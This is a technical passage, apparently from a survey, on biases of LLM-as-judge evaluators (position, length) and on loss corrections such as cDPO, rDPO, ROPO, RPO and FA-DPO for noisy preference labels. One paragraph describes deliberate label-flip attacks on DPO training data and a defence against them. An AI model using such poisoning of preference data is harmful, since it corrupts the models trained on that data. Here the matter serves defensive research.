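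Repeating the same prompt cannot replace swapping the order of the answers. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated runs, with reliability above 0.95, but were the most position-biased of the 21 judges. The first-shown answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 19.2 points for Qwen, 12.5 points for Gemini Flash and 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least biased judge. If f is the share of pairs on which a judge chooses the first position in both orders and s is the share on which it chooses the second in both, this difference equals (f − s)/2, ignoring ties. Order therefore decided the verdict on at least 38% of Qwen's pairs and 25% of Gemini Flash's.

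Averaging the verdicts from both orders removes position bias but doubles the labelling cost. It leaves other biases in place and can expose them. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's study, averaging raised the mean accuracy of 50 open-weight judges across eight benchmarks from 57.7% to 62.5%. But on LLMBar's adversarial comparisons, where the worse answer looks better on the surface, averaging lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 45.6% because position bias had been partly masking a preference for longer answers.

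### Length bias and other biases in current judges

To measure a bias other than position, researchers usually change one feature of a comparison and count the verdicts that change with it. *JudgeBiasBench*, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, does this for 12 biases, using human-labelled comparisons from HelpSteer3-Preference. For stylistic biases such as length, a language model rewrote each pair so that the worse answer gained the feature and the better one lost it. A stronger model then checked that the better answer was still better. The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

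sensitivity = (verdicts that were correct before the change and wrong after it) / (verdicts that were correct before it).

| Judge | Accuracy before change | Sensitivity, all biases | Length | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 66.0% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 22.2% | 41.2% | 45.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 80.4% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 25.4% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 12.3% | 30.5% | 9.1% |
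| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 11.8% | 22.5% | 7.9% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 9.6% |

More accurate judges tend to be less biased, but accuracy does not reliably predict bias. At the same accuracy, o4-mini is almost three times as sensitive to length as Claude-3.7-Sonnet. Among reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 both have an accuracy of about 83%, but their overall sensitivities are 11.4% and 23.3%, respectively.

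The sensitivity rate has two weaknesses. First, it counts verdicts that change from correct to wrong but ignores changes in the other direction, so it includes some random noise. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1,087 verdicts became wrong and 118 became correct, which is strong evidence of bias. For Claude-3.7-Sonnet, the counts were 384 and 291, so the net increase in wrong verdicts was only about 2% of the 4,504 comparisons. Second, the position test always moves the better answer from first place to second, so it detects judges that favour the first position but not those that favour the second, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in *BayesJudge*.

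These judges are also no longer current. On a different benchmark, Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6% of the verdicts of each of five 2026 language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, after subtracting changes expected by chance. The figure was 37% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o. Length bias had reversed, with GPT-3.5 Turbo favoring padded answers and all five newer models penalizing them, even rejecting some better answers because of the padding. Sensitivity to emotional tone had not declined. The cheaper typed decision models still had substantial position bias, up to 24%.

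Norman and colleagues report that length bias has almost vanished. They found correlations below 0.011 between length difference and verdict for all 21 judges, but this measure does not compare the judges' verdicts with human preferences. If people preferred shorter answers and a judge ignored length, the correlation would be zero even though the judge was biased relative to people. Developers should therefore measure length bias against human labels.

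### Why comparisons alone cannot reveal length bias

It is tempting to estimate length bias from the judge-labelled pool, which is far larger than the human-checked set. A common approach adds length to the Bradley–Terry model. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that this cannot work without further information. In their model, the probability that the judge prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b is σ of

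θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ,

where θ is an answer's quality, x is a fixed feature such as length, c is the judge's taste for that feature, and κ is its preference for the first position. Now choose any number δ, add δx to the quality of every answer, and subtract δ from c:

(θ_a + δx_a) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(x_a − x_b) + κ
= θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ.

Different combinations of answer quality and length bias can give the same predicted probabilities. Suppose a judge prefers a long answer to a short one 73% of the time when presentation order is balanced, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. The long answer may be better by 1. It may be equally good, with the judge's preference for length adding 1. Or it may be worse by 1, with that preference adding 2. More comparisons by the judge would measure the 73% more precisely without favouring any of these explanations.

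Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 pools of verdicts from four judges. They raised and lowered c by 1 and re-estimated the quality scores each time. The best achievable log-likelihood changed by 0.0000 in every pool, even after they increased the number of comparisons 26-fold. Software that includes a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible, will still output a value for c. The usual prior treats any part of apparent quality that varies with length as bias, which is right only if length and true quality are unrelated. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human scores, longer summaries really were better. Correcting for length there reduced the share of the best summaries the method found from 52% to 43%.

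The same problem affects reward models. A reward model can include length in an answer's score, and training on judge labels alone cannot separate a real advantage from the judge's length bias. Adding human labels makes it possible to separate the two if the annotators do not share that bias. When Xu and colleagues used human labels to fit a correction for length and formatting on one of LLMBar's adversarial subsets, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people rose from 58% to 86%.

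Xu and colleagues also use a small number of trusted labels, which they call anchors, to decide whether to apply a correction. The developer fits the model with and without the length term and keeps the correction only if the corrected model agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one. They simulated 6,000 decisions for each number of anchors, using 60 pools and five judges. The test wrongly approved a correction twice with five anchors and never with 10 or more, although with only 60 pools the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. The test is better at blocking harmful corrections than at approving useful ones, of which it approved only 34% with 10 anchors and 59% with 40. A human-checked set of several hundred comparisons easily provides this many anchors.

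The developer can instead have the judge compare the same content written at two lengths. Both versions have the same θ, so their quality cancels, leaving c(x_long − x_short) + κ. Showing the judge each pair in both orders separates κ from c. The same change in c now changed the log-likelihood by 10.8 with 8 pieces of content and by 172.7 with 40, so the data did measure c. The method assumes that the extra words add nothing of value. That was true by construction in the study, but real rewrites can change clarity as well as length. People should therefore compare a sample of the paired versions too, since a preference they share with the judge is not an error.

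Whether correction is worthwhile depends on the judge. Xu and colleagues tested 15 judges on pools of 30 answers in which elaboration was unrelated to quality. The task was to find the best five. For five cheap, biased judges, correction increased the share found by 20 to 32 percentage points (from 50% to 82% for Llama-3.1-8B). It did not help frontier judges such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, which already found all five, and it reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's share from 93% to 87%. The evidence is limited because only two of the five cheap judges had enough pools for a significance test, and a judge that already scores 100% has no room to improve. Still, the results suggest checking a judge for bias before paying for a correction.

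### DIAL: correcting position, then calibrating to people

The identification problem doesn't apply to position bias, because the order of the answers can change while the answers stay the same. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds on this in a three-part method that ranks chatbots using many AI judgments and few human ones.

Each judge k has its own score s_ki for each chatbot i and its own position effect b_k. The judge prefers chatbot i to chatbot j with probability σ(s_ki − s_kj + b_k) when i appears first and σ(s_ki − s_kj − b_k) when i appears second. If the comparisons connect all the chatbots, showing the judge one pair in both orders is enough in principle to separate b_k from the scores, but showing more pairs in both orders gives a better estimate.

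Second, DIAL extracts a consensus ranking from the position-corrected scores of all the judges. Third, it uses the human comparisons to calibrate that consensus. In the simplest version, human scores are the consensus scores multiplied by one unknown number, so the human labels have to estimate only that number. The adaptive version instead minimises

(average loss on human comparisons) + λ × (average loss on judge comparisons),

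with the human scores still tied to the consensus. A finite λ lets the human labels change the consensus itself. The method chooses λ by estimating how well each setting would predict a human comparison left out of the fit. It also considers the two extremes, ignoring the judges and fixing the consensus from their labels alone.

Calibrating a fixed consensus of the judges helps because it requires estimating fewer quantities. With N chatbots and n human comparisons, human-only estimation has an expected excess loss of about (N − 1)/(2n), which is 0.024 for 20 chatbots and 400 comparisons. Calibration reduces this to 1/(2n), or about 0.001, plus a penalty for any real difference between the consensus and human preferences. This penalty does not shrink as n grows, so human-only estimation eventually has the lower expected loss unless the consensus is exactly right.

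Cai and colleagues tested DIAL with more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges. Its scores for 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena agreed well with a held-out human ranking even with few human labels. Estimation from human labels alone needed 800 comparisons to give finite scores reliably. When the researchers cut the judge data to 2,000 comparisons, the version with a fixed consensus stopped improving as human labels were added, but the adaptive version kept improving. DIAL scores whole chatbots, so a developer cannot use it to identify which individual training labels are flips. Its consensus can also retain any length bias that the judges share, unless there are enough human labels to change it.

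### Correcting a win rate

Developers often need only one number from the judge, such as how often a new policy beats an old one. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, adjusts that number for the judge's errors. Let w be the new policy's true win rate and w′ the rate according to the judge. Let q₁ be the probability that the judge is right when people prefer the new policy, and q₀ the probability that it is right when they prefer the old one. The judge reports a win either correctly or by mistake, so

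w′ = q₁w + (1 − q₀)(1 − w), which gives w = (w′ + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose the judge reports a 60% win rate, with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. The corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/0.6 = 50%, so the apparent improvement comes entirely from the judge's errors. The earlier adjustment for human error uses the same formula, with the annotator as the imperfect test and both probabilities set to 1 − h.

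The drawback is that the correction divides by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, so it magnifies every sampling error when the judge is imperfect. Suppose 300 human-checked comparisons contain 150 human votes for each policy. Even with unlimited judge labels, the corrected estimate of 50% has a margin of error of about 7.3 points, which is less precise than the 5.7 points from the human labels alone.

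Real judges can be much worse than this one. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges against human votes for three pairs of chatbots, using a tenth of the votes (41 to 49 comparisons) to estimate the judges' errors. J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. Rogan–Gladen gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which are almost useless. The best alternatives, including a tuned form of prediction-powered inference, gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide. Chen and colleagues also prove that even the basic form of prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect.

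Rogan–Gladen does have the advantage of staying valid when the true win rate differs between the human-checked set and the pool, as long as q₀ and q₁ stay the same (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*). That condition often fails when the answers come from a different model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark answers to biology questions as correct or incorrect. J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B, barely better than guessing. Using one model's error rates to correct the other's score creates a bias proportional to 1/J, and in Fiedler's tests this bias was large enough to make the better model look worse with high apparent confidence. A developer comparing a trained policy with its starting model should therefore collect human labels on new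 answers from the trained policy to check whether the judge's error rates still hold.

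## Correcting the loss with an estimated flip rate

The simplest way to use an estimate of the judge's flip rate ε is to change the training loss. This leaves the judge's labels as they are and applies the same correction to every comparison in the pool. The two standard versions are conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO). Both also work for reward models, because they change only how the loss depends on the margin m. Below, ℓ(m) is the ordinary loss, −log σ(m).

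### cDPO: smoothing the labels

Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper, proposed cDPO in 2023. It counts each label as partly a vote for the other answer:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m).

The slope of the cDPO loss is σ(m) − (1 − ε), which is zero at m = log((1 − ε)/ε), or 1.39 when ε = 0.2. Training raises smaller margins towards this value and lowers larger ones. The ordinary loss has no minimum at a finite margin, so if a model can memorise its training data, training keeps raising all the margins, including those of pairs with flipped labels. cDPO limits how confidently the model can fit these wrong labels.

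However, cDPO weakens the learned preference further instead of undoing the flips. In the earlier example, random flips at a rate of 20% reduce answer A's share of the labels from 90% to 74%. cDPO then gives the opposite of each label a 20% weight, so the model learns a preference of 0.8 × 74% + 0.2 × 26%, or about 64%. The flips cut the score gap between A and B from 2.2 to 1.05, and the smoothing cuts it to 0.59.

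### rDPO: subtracting the flips

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, showed that a different combination of the same two terms removes the bias:

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why, let M be the margin in favour of the answer that the trusted label ranks higher. The judge's label is correct with probability 1 − ε, in which case m = M, and flipped with probability ε, in which case m = −M. The expected rDPO loss is therefore

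{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)ℓ(M) − εℓ(−M)] + ε[(1 − ε)ℓ(−M) − εℓ(M)]} / (1 − 2ε)
= [(1 − ε)² − ε²] ℓ(M) / (1 − 2ε)
= ℓ(M).

The ℓ(−M) terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. So on average, a judge label contributes the same loss as the trusted label would, and the score gap in the example returns to 2.2.

The logistic function makes both corrections simpler. Because σ(−m) = e^(−m) σ(m), it follows that ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, and

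cDPO loss = ℓ(m) + εm,
rDPO loss = ℓ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε).

cDPO adds a penalty proportional to the margin, and rDPO adds a bonus proportional to it. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the margin of a single comparison when ε is 0.2.

| Margin m | Ordinary loss | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.34 |

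rDPO pushes harder on every comparison, including the flipped ones, because flips weaken the average push towards the better answer. Under the ordinary loss, they reduce it from σ(−M) to σ(−M) − ε. rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to every push. This extra push favours the better answer on a share 1 − ε of comparisons and the worse answer on a share ε, so its average effect is ε towards the better answer, which cancels the reduction.

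In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use the same identity to defend against deliberate label flips. For a simplified log-linear policy, reversing a label shifts the gradient by an amount that stays fixed throughout training. An attacker's flips have no constant rate to subtract, so Yang, Xu and Lai discard the comparisons whose reversal would shift the gradient most.

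The two corrections, cDPO and rDPO, are easy to confuse. In TRL, a widely used open-source training library, `label_smoothing` sets ε for both, and `loss_type="robust"` selects rDPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints the cDPO formula under the name rDPO. The two move margins in opposite directions, so the sign in the code is worth checking.

### Unlimited margins and overfitting

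At ε = 0.2, the rDPO loss is ℓ(m) − m/3. It equals 0.69 at a margin of 0, −0.54 at 2 and −3.33 at 10, then falls by about a third for each further unit of margin. Training can therefore lower the loss without limit by increasing the margin on a single comparison.

The proof above concerns averages, so it does not rule this out. If the model must treat many comparisons alike, the flipped labels among them counteract the correct ones and limit the shared margin. But a pool usually contains each comparison once, with one label, so a model flexible enough to memorise the pool can raise every labelled margin at once, including those of the flipped labels.

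Chance can cause the same problem in small groups. Suppose a model gives ten comparisons the same score, and people would choose the same answer in all of them. At a 20% flip rate, an average of two labels are flipped, but 38% of the time at most one is. The labels then agree more often than the assumed rate implies, and the group's total rDPO loss has no minimum.

In DPO, large margins mean the policy has moved far from the reference model. With β at 0.1, a margin of 10 means training has multiplied the odds of the preferred answer over the other by e^100. A developer using rDPO should therefore watch the margins during training and stop when accuracy no longer improves on human-checked comparisons held out from both training and the final test. Capping the margin also helps, but the corrected loss is then no longer exactly unbiased.

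General-purpose regularisation is less promising. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) flipped some preference labels in DPO training data for summarisation and dialogue. Raising β did not reduce the harm, and more dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, made the policies worse. They tested ordinary DPO, so regularisation might work better on rDPO's runaway margins.

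### When the flip rate is wrong

The correction is exact only if the developer uses the true flip rate. If the developer uses ε̂ instead, the same calculation gives an expected loss of

[(1 − ε − ε̂)ℓ(M) − (ε̂ − ε)ℓ(−M)] / (1 − 2ε̂) = ℓ(M) + sM, where s = (ε − ε̂)/(1 − 2ε̂).

If ε̂ is too low, s is positive, and the result is the same as smoothing clean labels at rate s. If ε̂ is too high, s is negative, and the loss rewards larger margins without limit. The table shows the score gap that rDPO learns from unlimited data when the true flip rate is 20%, both for comparisons where 90% of people prefer A and for comparisons where everyone does.

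| Rate used (ε̂) | s | Gap, 90% prefer A | Gap, everyone prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 0.20 | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 1.39 | 1.95 |
| 15% | 0.07 | 1.68 | 2.56 |
| 20% (correct) | 0 | 2.20 | no limit |
| 25% | −0.10 | 3.89 | no limit |
| 30% | −0.25 | no limit | no limit |

Even with perfect labels, no finite margin minimizes the loss for a unanimous preference, but the push to increase the margin fades as the margin grows. If ε̂ is too high, the push never falls below −s.

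Overestimating the flip rate does more harm than underestimating it. For the 90% preference, an estimate five points too high inflates the gap by 1.7, while one five points too low shrinks it by 0.5. If the flips are random, an underestimate is never worse than no correction. The lower end of the interval from the human-checked set is therefore a sensible choice for ε̂.

In the previous section's example, 300 human-checked comparisons gave an estimated flip rate of 15%, with a plausible range of 8% to 22%. Correcting with 8% would be cautious. If the true rate is 15%, s is 0.08, so the correction removes a little less than half of the effect of the flips. Correcting with 15% would be exact if the estimate is right, but if the true rate is 8%, s is −0.10 and margins grow without limit. With 2,000 human-checked comparisons and a well-measured human error rate, the lower end of the range rises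 to 12.7%. Correcting with that value gives an s of only 0.03 if the true rate is 15%. Much of the benefit of checking more comparisons is that it permits a stronger correction.

Using the raw disagreement rate, 22% in this example, as the flip rate would be risky because it includes the annotators' own mistakes, which can make the correction too strong. Mistakes that annotators share with the judge matter less because they make the correction too weak, which is the safer error.

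The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.05 to 0.2 as the range of flip rates ε that covers most real annotation noise. Published error rates are often higher. Gao and colleagues list 15% to 42% for AI judges across several datasets. But these rates also include human error, so the handbook's range is a reasonable starting point if the human-checked set is very small.

Even an accurate overall flip rate is too low for some comparisons and too high for others. The judge described in the previous section had a flip rate of 27% on close calls, 3% on easy comparisons, and 15% overall. With ε̂ at 15%, s is 0.17 on the close calls and −0.17 on the easy ones, so rDPO undercorrects the first group and inflates the margins of the second. Estimating flip rates for individual comparisons, which the next section covers, can avoid both errors.

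### A bounded alternative

Another way to use ε is to correct the model's predictions instead of the loss. If the model gives the labelled winner a probability of σ(m), and the judge flips labels at rate ε̂, then the probability of seeing that label is (1 − ε̂)σ(m) + ε̂σ(−m). The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

bounded loss = −log[(1 − ε̂)σ(m) + ε̂σ(−m)].

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues considered this loss and rejected it because its expectation differs from the clean loss. Its optimum is still correct. In the example, the predicted share of labels for A matches the observed 74% exactly when the model's own preference for A is 90%. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, independently derived the same loss up to a constant and recommend it for both reward models and DPO.

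The main advantage of this loss is its floor, which is 0.22 when ε̂ is 0.2, so a single comparison gains almost nothing from a very large margin. The loss also limits the influence of labels that the model strongly contradicts. At a margin of −2, the push is 0.23, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary loss and 1.21 for rDPO, and it approaches zero at more negative margins. This protects the model from flipped labels once it has learned roughly the right preferences. However, a model that starts out confidently wrong will learn slowly from correct labels.

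Wang and colleagues prove that setting ε̂ too high does not harm the optimum, and they point out that cDPO and rDPO lack this property. However, their proof assumes that people always prefer the same answer. When preferences are mixed, the bounded loss has the same optimum as rDPO, so the last rows of the table still apply. The floor keeps the loss from falling without limit, but setting ε̂ to 25% still inflates the gap for a 90% preference to 3.89.

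### What the correction costs and what it can gain

Correcting the loss cannot restore the information lost to flipped labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels. At ε = 0.1 this multiplier is about 1.6, so 50,000 judge labels are worth about 32,000 clean ones. At ε = 0.3 it is about 6.3, and the same labels are worth about 8,000. At ε = 0.4 it is 25, and they are worth only 2,000, about the size of a large human-checked set.

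The correction adds variance, partly because it subtracts two noisy quantities and divides by a small number. For one comparison with margin M, the variance of the rDPO loss due to flips is ε(1 − ε)M²/(1 − 2ε)². It grows with the square of the margin, which is another reason to keep margins moderate.

The potential gain is also limited. Random flips only shrink score gaps, and for small gaps the shrinkage is close to a constant factor of 1 − 2ε. In DPO, a developer can offset a constant factor by lowering β, without estimating ε. Large gaps shrink by more, so the correction has an advantage over tuning β only for large gaps. If an experiment adds flips but keeps β fixed, some of rDPO's measured gains may therefore be ones that retuning β would also have achieved.

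### The 2024 experiments

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a guarantee for rDPO. The expected reward of the trained policy falls short of the best possible by an amount that shrinks in proportion to

1/(1 − 2ε) × √(k/N),

where k is the number of trained parameters and N the number of comparisons. The result applies to log-linear policies, in which training adjusts only the last layer of the model. It also assumes that flips are random, that ε is known, that the parameters stay within a fixed bound, and that the answers in the data are varied enough. The bound on the parameters excludes the runaway margins described above. For full neural networks, part of their error bound does not vanish however much data the developer collects.

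In their first experiment, GPT-2 Large completed film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They dropped pairs with nearly equal rewards and trained on 10,000 comparisons. They flipped 40% of the labels themselves, so they knew the true flip rate. After 1,000 steps, the mean reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.99 for rDPO, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. With a separate reward model followed by reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.78 without correction, 0.87 with the cDPO loss and 0.94 with the rDPO loss. This setting suits rDPO well, because the flips were random by design and nearly all the true preferences were clear.

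Their second experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where the flip rate is unknown. They tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4 and chose 0.1 based on accuracy on part of the test set. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved the win rate by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. They ran cDPO with the value of ε that worked best for rDPO, which may have put cDPO at a disadvantage. That value, 0.1, is well below the 25% of labels in this dataset that Xu and colleagues reversed as probable mistakes, which is consistent with the advice to choose a low value.

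In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on three datasets, with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped. They concluded that neither cDPO nor rDPO reliably offset the noise, even after searching for the best ε for each dataset and noise level. rDPO did worse than DPO in all six comparisons without added flips, better in three of six at 20%, and better in all six at 40%. This pattern suggests that rDPO helps when flips are common and hurts when they are rare. The cDPO results are harder to trust because the appendix swaps cDPO's two weights. If the training code had the same mistake, the policy would have learned mostly from reversed labels.

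Their own method, ROPO (robust preference optimization), needs no estimate of ε. It adds a second term, σ(−m), to the ordinary loss and gives it 14 times as much weight. Since σ(−M) + σ(M) = 1, the expected value of this term under random flips is

(1 − ε)σ(−M) + εσ(M) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(−M).

The same model minimises this expression for any ε below one half. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) places the term in a broader class of symmetric losses with this property. However, the term cannot represent the strength of a preference, because its optimum is full confidence in the majority's choice, whether the majority is 51% or 99%.

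ROPO also drops the 20% of comparisons with the highest loss and replaces some of them with pairs that include newly generated answers. In one test, flipped labels made up 60% of the comparisons with the highest ROPO loss but only about 34% of those with the highest DPO loss. On the UltraFeedback dataset with 40% of labels flipped, Mistral-7B scored 82.7% with DPO, 83.2% with rDPO and 87.7% with the full method. The new loss alone reached 86.3%, and filtering raised this to 88.1%, so the loss seems to contribute more than the filtering, which Liang and colleagues call the most effective part.

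### Newer comparisons

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B on the HH-RLHF and TL;DR datasets, using GPT-5 to pick the winners. They searched for the best settings for each baseline. The table compares their results with those of Liang and colleagues. Each figure is the average percentage-point change in win rate relative to uncorrected training.

| Experiment | Correction | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
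|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, DPO | cDPO | −5.4 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| Liang and colleagues, DPO | rDPO | −1.9 | +1.2 | +3.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, DPO | cDPO | −3.0 | −1.7 | +0.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, DPO | rDPO | +7.5 | +9.9 | +15.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, reward models | cDPO loss | +0.5 | −0.3 | +1.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, reward models | rDPO loss | −1.1 | +1.4 | +3.0 |

In both studies, rDPO helps more as flips become more common, while cDPO barely improves on DPO at any flip rate. The studies disagree about how much rDPO helps, and some of the larger gains probably have little to do with flips. With Llama on TL;DR and no added flips, rDPO raised the win rate from DPO's 72.2% to 85.9%. DPO was evidently a weak baseline there, because IPO, a variant with a squared loss and no correction for flips, reached 86.5%.

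The small gains for reward models fit the earlier point about score gaps. To test a reward model, Wang and colleagues had the starting model write 20 answers and picked the one the reward model scored highest. Only the ranking matters in this test, and random flips mostly preserve it. The correction might help more in reinforcement learning, where the size of the gaps also matters.

The bounded loss did better than rDPO. In DPO training, its win rate averaged over both datasets and all three noise levels was 85.9% with Llama, compared with 84.7% for rDPO, and 79.4% with Qwen, compared with 74.5%. For reward models, it led by about 4 points with both Llama and Qwen. Because the loss's inventors ran the comparison, an independent test would be more convincing.

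Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, also found that rDPO did better than ordinary DPO and cDPO did worse. They trained Llama-2-7B on the same two datasets with 20%, 30% or 40% of labels flipped, then had GPT-5.1 compare each policy's answers with ordinary DPO's on 800 prompts. rDPO won more often than it lost in every setting, by 22 to 41 percentage points, while cDPO lost more often than it won, by 9 to 24 points. Dr.DPO, a variant based on distributionally robust optimization, beat rDPO in five of the six settings.

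Ray Chowdhury and colleagues knew the injected flip rate, ε, in their film-review experiment. In their HH-RLHF experiment they searched for the best value, as did Liang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. A search can find a value that works well for reasons unrelated to flips, such as a poorly tuned β. None of these three studies estimated ε from trusted labels, such as a small human-checked set, and then trained with the estimate, so they do not measure how much harm an estimate that is several points off would do. The calculations above suggest that an underestimate would do little harm but an overestimate could do a lot.

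### One flip rate cannot correct systematic bias

The corrections above assume that every comparison has the same chance of a flip. With real judges, that chance varies between comparisons, and the correction can then increase the error. In the background section's example of a judge that favours length, the overall flip rate is 20%, but A, the shorter answer, wins only 36% of the judge's labels although 90% of people prefer it. With ε̂ = 0.2, rDPO converts the 36% into (0.36 − 0.2)/0.6, or 27%. The formula moves every preference away from an even split, so it strengthens a preference that points the wrong way.

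*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) found a similar danger with Dr.DPO, another robust method. It compared random flips with flips that depended on answer length and created a preference for shorter answers. When the length-dependent flips affected 20% or more of the labels, Dr.DPO did worse than ordinary DPO. A developer who finds large differences in flip rate between groups of comparisons should therefore not apply a single overall rate.

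## Correcting or reweighting individual comparisons

A judge's flip rate varies between comparisons, so several methods estimate how likely each label is to be wrong and adjust its influence on training. Most of them rely on the predictions of the model being trained, which can work well when flips are random but can make the labels worse when the judge has a systematic bias.

### The chance that a label is correct

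Bayes' rule combines the judge's flip rate with the current model's prediction. If the model gives the labelled winner a probability of σ(m), the label is correct with probability

w = (1 − ε)σ(m) / [(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)].

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the model gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.1. The judge would make this choice correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and by mistake with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The label is therefore correct with probability 0.08/0.26, or about 31%.

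A developer can use this number in several ways, and the table shows how strongly each one pushes up this comparison's margin, currently −2.2.

| Option | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the label | ℓ(m) | 0.90 |
| Down-weight it | wℓ(m) | 0.28 |
| Soften it | wℓ(m) + (1 − w)ℓ(−m) | 0.21 |
| Drop it | none | 0 |
| Flip it | ℓ(−m) | −0.10 |

The developer can also send the comparison to a person, which is most useful when w is near 50% and the judge's label provides almost no information.

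Softening never reverses a label if ε is below one half. Its push, w − σ(m), stays positive but shrinks towards zero as the model disagrees more strongly with the label. The bounded loss in the previous section has the same push, so a method that softens the labels and recalculates w at every step is using that loss, and differs only in how it obtains ε.

### RPO: estimating reliability during training

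Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization*, estimate ε from the judge's labels alone. Their method, RPO (unrelated to ROPO), has four steps:

1. Start by assuming that 90% of labels are correct.
2. For each batch of comparisons, use Bayes' rule to calculate w for every label.
3. Train the policy on the softened labels.
4. Move the assumed reliability a tenth of the way towards the batch's average w, then repeat.

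This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when some quantities are hidden. Here the hidden quantity is whether each label is correct. RPO can estimate a separate reliability for each judge, but the main experiments used a single one, so every comparison has the same ε, although each label has its own w.

Under the formula above, a label that the model strongly contradicts loses its influence while the estimated reliability exceeds one half. A low w does not turn training towards the opposite answer in that case, although the paper describes it that way.

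RPO uses no trusted labels. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI model compares answers with reference answers, it raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% with DPO to 35.5%, and Llama-3-8B's from 40.8% to 44.1%. The Mistral result depends heavily on the starting reliability. With starting values of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 instead of 0.9, the win rate was about 31%, a gain of less than 3 points instead of 7. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) tested a later version of RPO on 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. It gave no overall improvement over ordinary DPO, with an average win rate of 49.2% against it.

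### FA-DPO: predicting flips from features

Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), which Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) introduced in *When Human Preferences Flip*, gives each comparison its own flip rate. A logistic regression predicts it:

ε(x) = σ(ω₀ + ω · h(x)),

where h(x) is a list of features and the coefficients ω are learned. The features are the two answers' average length, average log-probability and average DPO score, along with the absolute difference between the answers on each measure. The predicted rate then goes into the bounded loss. At ε(x) = 0.5 the comparison has no effect, and above 0.5 training pushes towards the other answer, so FA-DPO can both drop and flip labels.

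The method first uses the partly trained policy to fit the flip model, then alternates between updating the two, for example every 50 batches. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97–99% with the initial fit and 77–85% without it.

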